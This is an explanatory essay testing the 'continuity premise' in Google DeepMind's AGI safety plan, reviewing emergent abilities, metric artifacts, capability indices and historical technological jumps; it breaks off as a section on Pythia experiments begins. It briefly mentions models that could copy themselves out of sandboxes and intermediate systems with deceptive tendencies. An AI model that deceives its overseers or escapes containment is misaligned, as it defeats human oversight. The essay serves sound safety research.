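# Abrupt and smooth capability gains in language models as a test of the continuity premise in AI safety plans

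## What the continuity premise says and what would count against it

The continuity premise is the assumption that AI systems become generally more capable without large sudden jumps, as long as developers increase the resources they put into building them only gradually. Several AI developers' safety plans rely on some version of it, since gradual change would let them find and fix problems one model generation at a time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit version, which it calls "approximate continuity" and lists as the fifth of its five core assumptions. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

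### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training the model on a vast amount of text. After each batch of text, they adjust the numbers slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Further training produces a model that can follow instructions, write software or work through a mathematics problem.

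Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and Shah and colleagues use this estimate.

Loss is the error that training reduces. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

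A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, a well-known one, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks quickly stop being useful for comparing the best models, because those models all come to score near the maximum.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that links loss to compute, data and model size. It is usually a power law, under which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage (about 11%, if loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05). Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose work Shah and colleagues review, found that language models follow such a law across six orders of magnitude. People deploy models for what they can do, so the dispute over continuity is about whether capabilities rise steadily as loss steadily falls.

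### Approximate continuity in Google DeepMind's plan

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, data, and research and development effort, without large discontinuous jumps relative to these inputs. They want to exclude a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, because they think a major problem that nobody foresaw would very likely arise after such a step.

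They do not assume that progress will be approximately continuous in calendar time. Another of their core assumptions is that AI systems may come to do much of the work of AI research, producing better systems that do still more of it. Capabilities could then rise sharply within a very short time. They think approximate continuity would still hold because automated researchers count as research effort, so the inputs would rise sharply too. Progress would be abrupt when plotted against time but would keep roughly its earlier slope when plotted against effort. They expect AI systems to take over much of the safety work as well, so the labour spent on preparation would also grow.

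In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs as a jump, because it has much the same implications. Without the footnote, one could defend the premise by pointing out that a curve was technically unbroken, however steep. But research effort, especially automated research effort, is hard to measure, so a defender could still explain away almost any surprise by appealing to effort that nobody outside the company has counted. The premise is testable only if someone estimates the inputs separately from the result.

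The plan relies on this assumption in two ways. First, developers can test their safety methods step by step, expecting any flawed assumption to become apparent at some intermediate level of capability, before it becomes catastrophic. Second, they can prepare only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", leaving arbitrarily powerful systems for later. In practice this means building defences slightly before they are needed, such as better detection of misuse as models get better at hacking, or stronger sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run models) before models become able to copy themselves out. Developers still need foresight, but extrapolating trends is enough. Shah and colleagues add that developers need to know what their present models can do to extrapolate the right trends, and they count on users to discover abilities that the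 company missed.

*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on why AI safety researchers disagree so persistently, explains why this could work. If progress is continuous, there will be intermediate systems, such as ones that have deceptive tendencies but are still bad at deceiving. Researchers can study these, learn which methods fail, and try again. If progress is discontinuous, they may learn little about the systems that come after a jump by studying the ones before it. The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell", which is understandable given how much depends on it.

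The continuity premise, even if true, would not make AI development safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats AI capability and the capacity to control it as two curves. The gap between them widens whenever capability rises faster than control, even without a jump. The same analysis points out that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, but it does mean that developers have to act on the warnings continuity gives them.

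### The three tolerances

Shah and colleagues don't require progress to be perfectly predictable. Less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, which become impractical at the extreme, but a developer can handle some surprises with emergency work. Shah and colleagues accept sudden gains that meet three conditions.

1. *Not too large.* A model must not go from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in a single jump. The severe harms they worry about depend on carrying out complex plans, and a plan with many steps fails if the model is unreliable at any of them. A moderately large jump still carries some risk.
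2. *Not too frequent.* Surprises have to be rare enough that developers can deal with each one at reasonable expense. Crash programmes are costly, and no company can run on them permanently.
3. *Not too general.* A sudden gain has to stay within a narrow capability. If a model improves sharply at one thing only, its other weaknesses will probably keep it from completing real tasks, which limits the danger.

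All three conditions have to hold at the same time. One enormous jump on a narrow but dangerous task would violate the first, even if the jump was rare and local.

### The case for the premise

Four claims support the assumption:

1. Large jumps are rare in the history of technologies that people work hard to improve.
2. Scores on broad benchmarks tend to rise without sudden, large jumps as developers scale models up in the ordinary way.
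3. Unpredictable gains on narrow tasks do occur, but infrequently, and almost never from chance level to above 90% in one round of scaling.
4. Specific arguments for why future AI should progress by jumps are weak.

The claims about benchmarks rest on studies of language models of different sizes, and the historical claim rests on an argument and a survey. The argument is that when thousands of researchers work on one goal, the work splits into many subproblems. If the subproblems depend on one another, the others still limit progress after a breakthrough in one. If they can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less than the individual contributions do. Researchers also pick the easy gains first, which leaves fewer big ones for later.

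The survey is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrived. If a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 delivers a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. In 38 trends, the researchers found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more.

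The average trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, but such jumps made up about 14% of its total progress. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper bound. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She also noticed that the growth rate had changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

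The survey supports the premise only indirectly, because it measures jumps against years, while the premise is about inputs. Nuclear weapons were some seven thousand years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they followed the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than any earlier spending on explosives research. The jump might be smaller when measured against inputs, but nobody has calculated by how much. The argument about subproblems also predicts that heavily optimised trends should be smoother than neglected ones, which Grace lists as a question still to investigate. Her data weakly support this prediction, since measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, jumped much more often than measures closer to the purpose of the work.

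AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews several arguments that AI will be an exception, including the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that someone will find all at once. It finds none of them convincing but regards the matter as open. Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously, since many abilities may appear together once reasoning becomes coherent enough. They answer that other technologies have thresholds too, and jumps are still rare. That is a fair point about frequency, but by Grace's account thresholds played a part in at least three of the ten historical jumps (nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile). Shah and colleagues also concede that a radically different way of training models could bring a discontinuous improvement, though they think this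 unlikely.

### Four questions that often run together

People who argue about whether AI progress is "sudden" are often answering different questions.

A capability gain can be sudden in time or sudden relative to inputs. A commenter under *Continuity Assumptions* imagined a new learning algorithm that goes from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours of training. Every intermediate system would exist, but only for a few minutes, and the commenter doubted that this would help anyone. The essay's author replied that a developer with fast enough oversight could still stop the training partway. Both seem partly right. Continuity relative to inputs guarantees intermediate systems, but whether anyone has time to learn from them depends on how long the training run takes and who controls it.

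An average score across many tasks can rise smoothly even if models learn each task abruptly. If models learn each of a hundred tasks all at once, but each at a different model size, the average climbs one point at a time and looks smooth. A smooth average therefore doesn't rule out the sudden appearance of a single dangerous ability, and a sudden gain on one task is little evidence of how the average will change.

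Scores can jump with little real-world effect, or improve gradually until the effect is sudden. The first transatlantic telegraph put the speed of a short message about two thousand years ahead of trend, but it transmitted words so slowly that a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The speed and range of aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but this had no effect on the time it took to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane could first fly the whole distance and did so about four times as fast as the best passenger liner.

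Finally, a steep rise does not always surprise forecasters. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step, where a function jumps from one value to another, from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress. Anyone who had followed rocket speeds before 1957 could have predicted that intercontinental missiles would cross the ocean far faster than planes. Whether a rise is surprising also depends on which curve the forecaster extrapolates. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that fits the earlier ships better.

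### Capability indices and "months ahead of trend"

To test for broad jumps, researchers need a broad measure that doesn't wear out. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. It borrows from item-response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The basic formula is

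P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so the left-hand side becomes a model's average score.

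The researchers take a table of which model scored what on which benchmark (179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores in their paper) and use a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce it best. A model tested on two benchmarks links them, and a chain of such links connects models from years apart that were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit doesn't use dates or compute, so if the estimated abilities form a straight line over time, the method didn't create it. The line was roughly straight for the best models of their day.

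The formula determines only differences, so the scale needs two arbitrary anchors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also illustrates the effect of slope by comparing two equally difficult benchmarks. A model that rises from 140 to 150 would go from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallower slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper one.

"Months ahead of trend" expresses a gap on this scale as time, much as AI Impacts did with years. Suppose the line through the best models stands at 150 on 1 January and rises by 1.25 points a month. A model released on 1 September should then score 160. If it scores 165, its 5-point lead equals 4 months of progress, because the trend would not have reached 165 until the following 1 January. If the plausible range for the model's score is 162 to 168, its lead is between 1.6 and 6.4 months, before counting any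 doubt about the line itself.

On single benchmarks the same five points can look like almost anything:

| Invented benchmark | Expected score at 160 (on trend) | Expected score at 165 (the new model) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: difficulty 150, slope 0.2 | 88% | 95% |
| Hard: difficulty 165, slope 0.2 | 27% | 50% |
| Very steep: difficulty 162.5, slope 1.0 | 8% | 92% |

A reader would infer a breakthrough from the last row alone but ordinary progress from the first.

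The example still leaves out inputs, which the premise is about. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in four months. If the developer used 1.6 times the usual compute for that date, and its data and research were also four months ahead of schedule, the model would be four months early by the calendar but exactly on trend relative to inputs. A lead in months is therefore a reason to check the inputs, but it can't count against the premise by itself.

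Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend on an index Epoch AI built from cybersecurity benchmarks alone, with a wide 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether their index could detect a lasting acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories that contained no acceleration. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which should then be checked against other evidence.

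A single number can also hide a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that involves images. A highly specialised model can get a low score while being very good in its own field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that an index is also harder to interpret than the length of the tasks that models can complete, which is measured in everyday units. It may also matter that Google DeepMind funded the work of Ho and colleagues, and that Rohin Shah, the lead author of the safety plan, co-wrote it. The code is public, so others can check the fit.

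### What would break each tolerance

The limit on size is the easiest to test, because Shah and colleagues give a number for it. The limit fails if one model performs at chance on a task, the next scores above 90%, and the inputs grew by no more than usual between them. They write that new models rarely use ten times the training compute of existing ones, so a leap across a tenfold gap is weaker evidence than the same leap across a twofold gap, because a model trained with an intermediate amount of compute might have scored in between. Both models need the same tools and prompts, and enough attempts to reveal any partial ability in the earlier one. The task also has to matter for complex plans. A rise from 30% to 75% would be within the limit.

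The premise sets no numerical limit on how often surprises can occur, only the standard of reasonable expense. A workable test compares how often surprises arrive with how long developers take to deal with them. Surprises exceed what the premise tolerates if companies are repeatedly still building emergency safeguards for one unexpected ability when the next appears, or if they abandon safeguards because of the cost. Calendar time therefore matters again, because progress could be perfectly smooth relative to inputs and still produce surprises faster than people can respond, unless AI systems also speed up the response.

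The limit on generality fails if a model whose inputs were on trend scores well above trend on a broad index, by more than the uncertainty in its score and in the trend line. The gain has to appear across unrelated fields, since a few related benchmarks can pull an index up. A narrow jump could also stay within the limit as worded but undermine the reasoning behind it. Shah and colleagues tolerate narrow jumps because other weaknesses will probably hold the model back. If a model is already good at everything else that a dangerous task requires, a sudden gain in the one missing skill removes the last bottleneck, much as enough range did for aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic. Checking for this requires testing whether models can complete whole tasks, as well as counting how many benchmarks improved.

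## Scores across model sizes: emergent abilities and the dispute over metrics

Researchers usually look for jumps by giving the same test to a family of language models that differ mainly in size and plotting their scores against training compute. On many tests the scores climb steadily, but on others they stay at the level of guessing for several model sizes and then rise well above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of these late rises from earlier work, and researchers have argued ever since about how many of them are real.

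### Late rises in test scores

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed it. In practice they look for scores that stay near random up to some scale and are well above random beyond it. Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and a new question, which the model answers without further training.

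The examples come mainly from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The smallest model has 2.1 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. The largest, a version of PaLM, has 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about 770,000 times as many.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute before their scores began to rise. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the versions of Gopher and Chinchilla with about 7 billion parameters scored around the guessing rate, and the next larger model in each family scored much higher.

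In another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and without the changes they had suggested, so they had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

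Each of these curves has only a handful of points, so it matters how far apart the neighbouring models are. The compute figures that Wei and colleagues list give these gaps:

| Test | Model family | Last model near chance (parameters) | First model above chance (parameters) | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2-fold |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion | 5-fold |
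| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9-fold |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14-fold |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |

Even steady improvement would look like a jump across a 43-fold or 66-fold gap. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is harder to explain this way, since the compute only doubled. But the 13-billion-parameter model had not mastered arithmetic, and GPT-3 only got above chance on four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion parameters.

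Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks by eye from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. They labelled 67 emergent and 58 smoothly improving. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fit none of these descriptions, for example because the results were too noisy. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* also lists 67 emergent tasks from BIG-Bench and adds 51 from MMLU. There was no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

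Factors other than size also affected scores. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though both were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data, which included more code and more languages, and its more suitable architecture may explain the difference, but nobody ran the expensive experiments needed to separate these causes. Because data and research effort are inputs too, plotting scores against compute alone can make a gain look more or less surprising than it should.

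### How scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A family of models might get steadily better at choosing each token, while the scoring rule gives credit only when the whole answer is right.

Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

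P(whole answer right) = p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p).

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the per-token error rate. The exact-match score, which counts only wholly correct answers, rises to just 11% as per-token accuracy goes from 50% to 80%, then to 90% as per-token accuracy reaches 99%. This simple model assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but its curves look much like the published ones.

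The scoring rule can explain only part of an abrupt gain. For the exact-match score on a ten-token answer to rise from 11% to 90%, the per-token error has to fall twentyfold, from 20% to 1%. If that takes a thousandfold increase in compute, the exact-match score rises over the same range, passing through 35% and 60% on the way. In Schaeffer and colleagues' illustration, where per-token loss follows a power law in model size, longer answers shift the curve towards larger models but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. So if an exact-match score leaps from near zero to 90% between neighbouring models, the per-token error must also have fallen very fast, which the scoring rule can't explain.

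Multiple-choice questions can hide progress in a different way. A model is marked correct if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% turns a fail into a pass. The Brier score for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, and lower is better. The same change only improves it from 0.26 to 0.24.

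### Three tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic in four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, the ability appeared suddenly on longer answers. They then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. On that measure the models improved smoothly with size.

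They also tested the models on more problems. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred, so it will appear to lack the ability entirely. With enough problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks. This is good evidence against the claim that small models could do nothing. It is weaker evidence that performance improved smoothly with size, because the two largest models differed 26-fold in parameters and performance could have jumped somewhere between them.

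In the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules produced apparent jumps. Their statistic divides the total range of a model family's scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 get a 4, while scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50 get a 48. At most 5 of the 39 rules showed signs of emergence. In Wei's hand-compiled list, more than 92% of the emergent BIG-Bench cases were scored by exact match or multiple choice.

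That percentage is not decisive, because it depends on how common the two rules are. If most BIG-Bench tasks used them, most emergent tasks would too, whatever the cause. Researchers often scored the same BIG-Bench task by several rules, and the jumps did not show up under the others, which is better evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA appeared to jump, the jumps disappeared. They also warn that with some 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, a few curves will look abrupt by chance.

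In the third test, the researchers tried to produce emergence in image models, where as far as they knew nobody had reported it. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they instead counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, an ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that vision researchers don't normally use such harsh scoring, which may be why they had seen no emergence. The experiments show that a scoring rule can produce the pattern, but not that scoring rules explain every case in language models.

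*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* became more cautious in its conclusion between the preprint and the final version. The preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the final version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions say that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

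### Objections to the metric explanation

People often care about an all-or-nothing result, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. It argues that many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, are like this because they require a model to get several things right.

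Shah and colleagues concede this point, which matters a great deal for the complex plans behind the harms they fear most. If any error is fatal, a ten-step plan's chance of success is calculated the same way as a ten-token answer's. Raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 99% raises the plan's chance of success from 11% to 90%. (A system that can notice and repair its mistakes would do better at every level.) Someone who records only whether the plan succeeds will see mostly failures, then mostly successes, and will need to measure the steps as well to anticipate the change. The metric explanation is therefore reassuring only if developers are measuring the right steps in advance.

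Another objection, which Shah and colleagues also concede, is that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, so that its smoothness is partly hindsight. Counting wrong digits is an obvious way to score sums, but it is less obvious what to count in software, where one wrong token can break the program and a good program may share few tokens with the reference answer. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the mirage paper does not explain how to tell which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". The existence of a smooth curve does not settle whether anyone can forecast them in practice.

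Some jumps might also survive a change of metric. Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2022 and rescored three text-generation tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But this check is weaker evidence than it seemed, because two of the measures, BLEU and ROUGE, are poorly suited to it. Both reward overlap with a reference answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both respond sharply to small changes in per-token error. BLEU can also give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because its score depends on matching runs of four words.

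A different result from the same paper is more of a problem for the metric explanation. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answer improved even among models that scored near chance, which could suggest hidden progress. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, loss on the wrong answers improved as well. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities in general, and the losses on correct and incorrect answers separated only at the scale where scores rose. The steady improvement in loss among smaller models may therefore not have been progress at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason to doubt smooth curves in general but doesn't refute them, because the Brier score results for LaMDA point the other way and one of the three tasks had only 32 questions.

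More recent work has mostly looked for abrupt changes in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on small transformers, which use the network design behind nearly all current language models. Several continuous measures of their behaviour shifted abruptly together, including vocabulary, word length and the distance between probability distributions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of abrupt change but not all, because other researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples.

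Much of this evidence concerns changes within a single model during training, while the original curves compare finished models of different sizes. A sudden change partway through a training run need not produce a jump between one product and the next. Still, these results make it hard to argue that sharp changes are always an artifact of scoring. It is unclear how many of the 137 cases on Wei's list were artifacts, because nobody has rescored them all with models at closely spaced sizes.

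### Chain-of-thought prompting

Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved maths problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning. Small models responded with fluent but illogical reasoning and scored worse than without the technique. It began to help at around 100 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) gives a score of 57% for a model trained with about 10²⁴ operations.

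The researchers tested some simpler explanations for the benefit. If it came only from the extra computation, a row of dots in place of the reasoning should have helped, but it didn't. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that the model was using the steps to reach its answer. The researchers also read 50 wrong answers from a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost correct, with a slip in calculation or one missing step, but exact-match scoring gave these answers zero.

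Shah and colleagues regard chain-of-thought prompting as a real threshold but not as a jump. Chain of thought overtakes ordinary prompting at a certain scale, but its scores rise smoothly with scale on average, and one method can overtake another without a jump in either method's scores.

This is right about what happens as models grow, but it is less reassuring about what happens when someone discovers the technique. An existing large model then improves at once, with no further training and very little research effort. Shah and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. A company can choose when to introduce its own methods for drawing out abilities, but if outsiders find one that works through ordinary access to a deployed model, users suddenly gain capabilities that no safety test has covered. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, required only a better prompt. Most academic comparisons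 keep the prompting and tools fixed as models get bigger, so they would miss a jump of this kind.

The model size at which an ability appears can also change. In early experiments, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 70 billion. Wei and colleagues note that another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Snell and others, which found that a little further training can unlock abilities that are already present but inaccessible in smaller models. Some abilities therefore seemed to arrive with scale partly because researchers had failed to elicit them from smaller models. Developers who can elicit an ability from a small model have warning that a larger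 one may show it without the same effort.

### The two largest jumps

Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence for jumps big enough to worry about. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model family went from chance to roughly 90% or higher, and gave GPT-3 on MAWPS and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect as examples.

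A 50-point limit is stricter on some tests than on others, because the score from guessing varies. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no test, so no gain from chance can exceed 50 points, and the limit excludes none of them. On a test with four options, the largest possible gain from chance is 75 points. The limit is demanding for arithmetic, where guessing gives almost nothing. The standard of "chance to above 90%" is fairer because it allows for each test's chance score.

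MAWPS is a collection of maths word problems, some of which take only one step. The result comes from chain-of-thought experiments by Wei and colleagues, who used four GPT-3 models with presumed sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues describe the increase in compute as more than tenfold. If the presumed sizes are right, and these models used as much compute as the original GPT-3 models of the same size, the increase was about 26-fold. The three smaller models are version 001 and the largest is version 002, so the largest may also have been trained differently.

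In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. A man who accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision even if he wins. But in the prompt's solved examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can learn the wrong rule and judge by the result. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

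OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that scores on the task fell across earlier models and then rose with GPT-4, and gives the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used for GPT-4, so Shah and colleagues rely on outside estimates that it was about ten times as much as for GPT-3.5.

The reversal had a precedent, however. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gives these scores for PaLM on the same task:

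| PaLM model (parameters) | Score on Hindsight Neglect |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% |

The last step used about nine times the compute and took PaLM from slightly below chance to just under the 90% line. This is close to being a third case, although the gain of 43.5 points would easily pass the 50-point test. The 8-billion-parameter model's score of 20% was far below chance, so it was not guessing. Apparently it had learned to go by the outcome, and larger models replaced that rule with the right one. Hindsight Neglect is therefore an odd example of an ability appearing from nothing, but it shows how badly extrapolation can fail, since a line drawn through the scores of the two smallest PaLM models would have predicted that the larger ones would do worse.

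An ability that was hard to predict in 2022 soon became common. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that most of the newer reasoning models it covers are nearly perfect on this type of task, however long they spend on it.

### Size, frequency and generality

The published record on the size of jumps favours Google DeepMind's premise. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only two cases near the limit, both involving at least a tenfold increase in compute, which is unusual from one model to the next. But the record is a poor test, because so few experiments used closely spaced models that the absence of large jumps over twofold steps means little. None of these studies tested anything like a complete dangerous task.

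The evidence on frequency is less favourable to the continuity premise. Shah and colleagues write that unpredictable gains on narrow tasks are relatively infrequent, yet Wei and colleagues labelled about a third of BIG-Bench tasks emergent, which is more than half of the tasks on which they saw a smooth or emergent rise. Metric artifacts and wide gaps between models must account for some of these. Most of the rest would not matter to a safety team, since the 67 tasks labelled emergent include understanding proverbs and guessing film titles from emoji. The premise requires only that surprises be tolerable, and these are harmless. But no one has found a feature that separates emergent tasks from smooth ones, so there is no particular reason to think that dangerous abilities emerge unpredictably less often than harmless ones.

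MMLU is the hardest case for the limit on generality. Shah and colleagues cite it as a broad benchmark with predictable scores, but in 2022 it was one of the main examples of emergence. Gopher and Chinchilla went from guessing to well above chance in one step of scale. Scores in all four subject groups rose together, most in the humanities and social sciences and least in the sciences. The steps were 43-fold and 66-fold, so this is weak evidence of a true jump. The multiple-choice format may also have contributed, since a model that can't reliably connect an answer with its letter will fail in every subject. Even so, breadth doesn't guarantee a smooth curve if the tasks share a bottleneck.

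GPT-4 is a better guide to what one generation of scaling looked like in practice. OpenAI reported that it scored 86.4% on MMLU, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, the score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400. Many human candidates score in that range, so this moderate gain moved the model from about the 10th percentile of test-takers to about the 90th. Other tests showed little or no improvement. GPT-4 stayed at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of a graduate admissions test, and both models were below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

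## Controlled training experiments: sudden learning inside smooth averages

Comparisons of finished models do not show what happened during training. Researchers can study this in small models by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and by repeating the run from different random starting values, called seeds. This shows when a skill forms and whether it forms at the same point every time. In many such experiments, individual skills form suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. This is compatible with the continuity premise, which is about general capabilities, provided that the sudden steps happen at different times.

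### Single skills in the Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four elementary skills in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. One test prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. Another is a sentence about Mary and John, and the model has to predict which name comes next. A model counts as having the skill if it gives the right token the highest probability.

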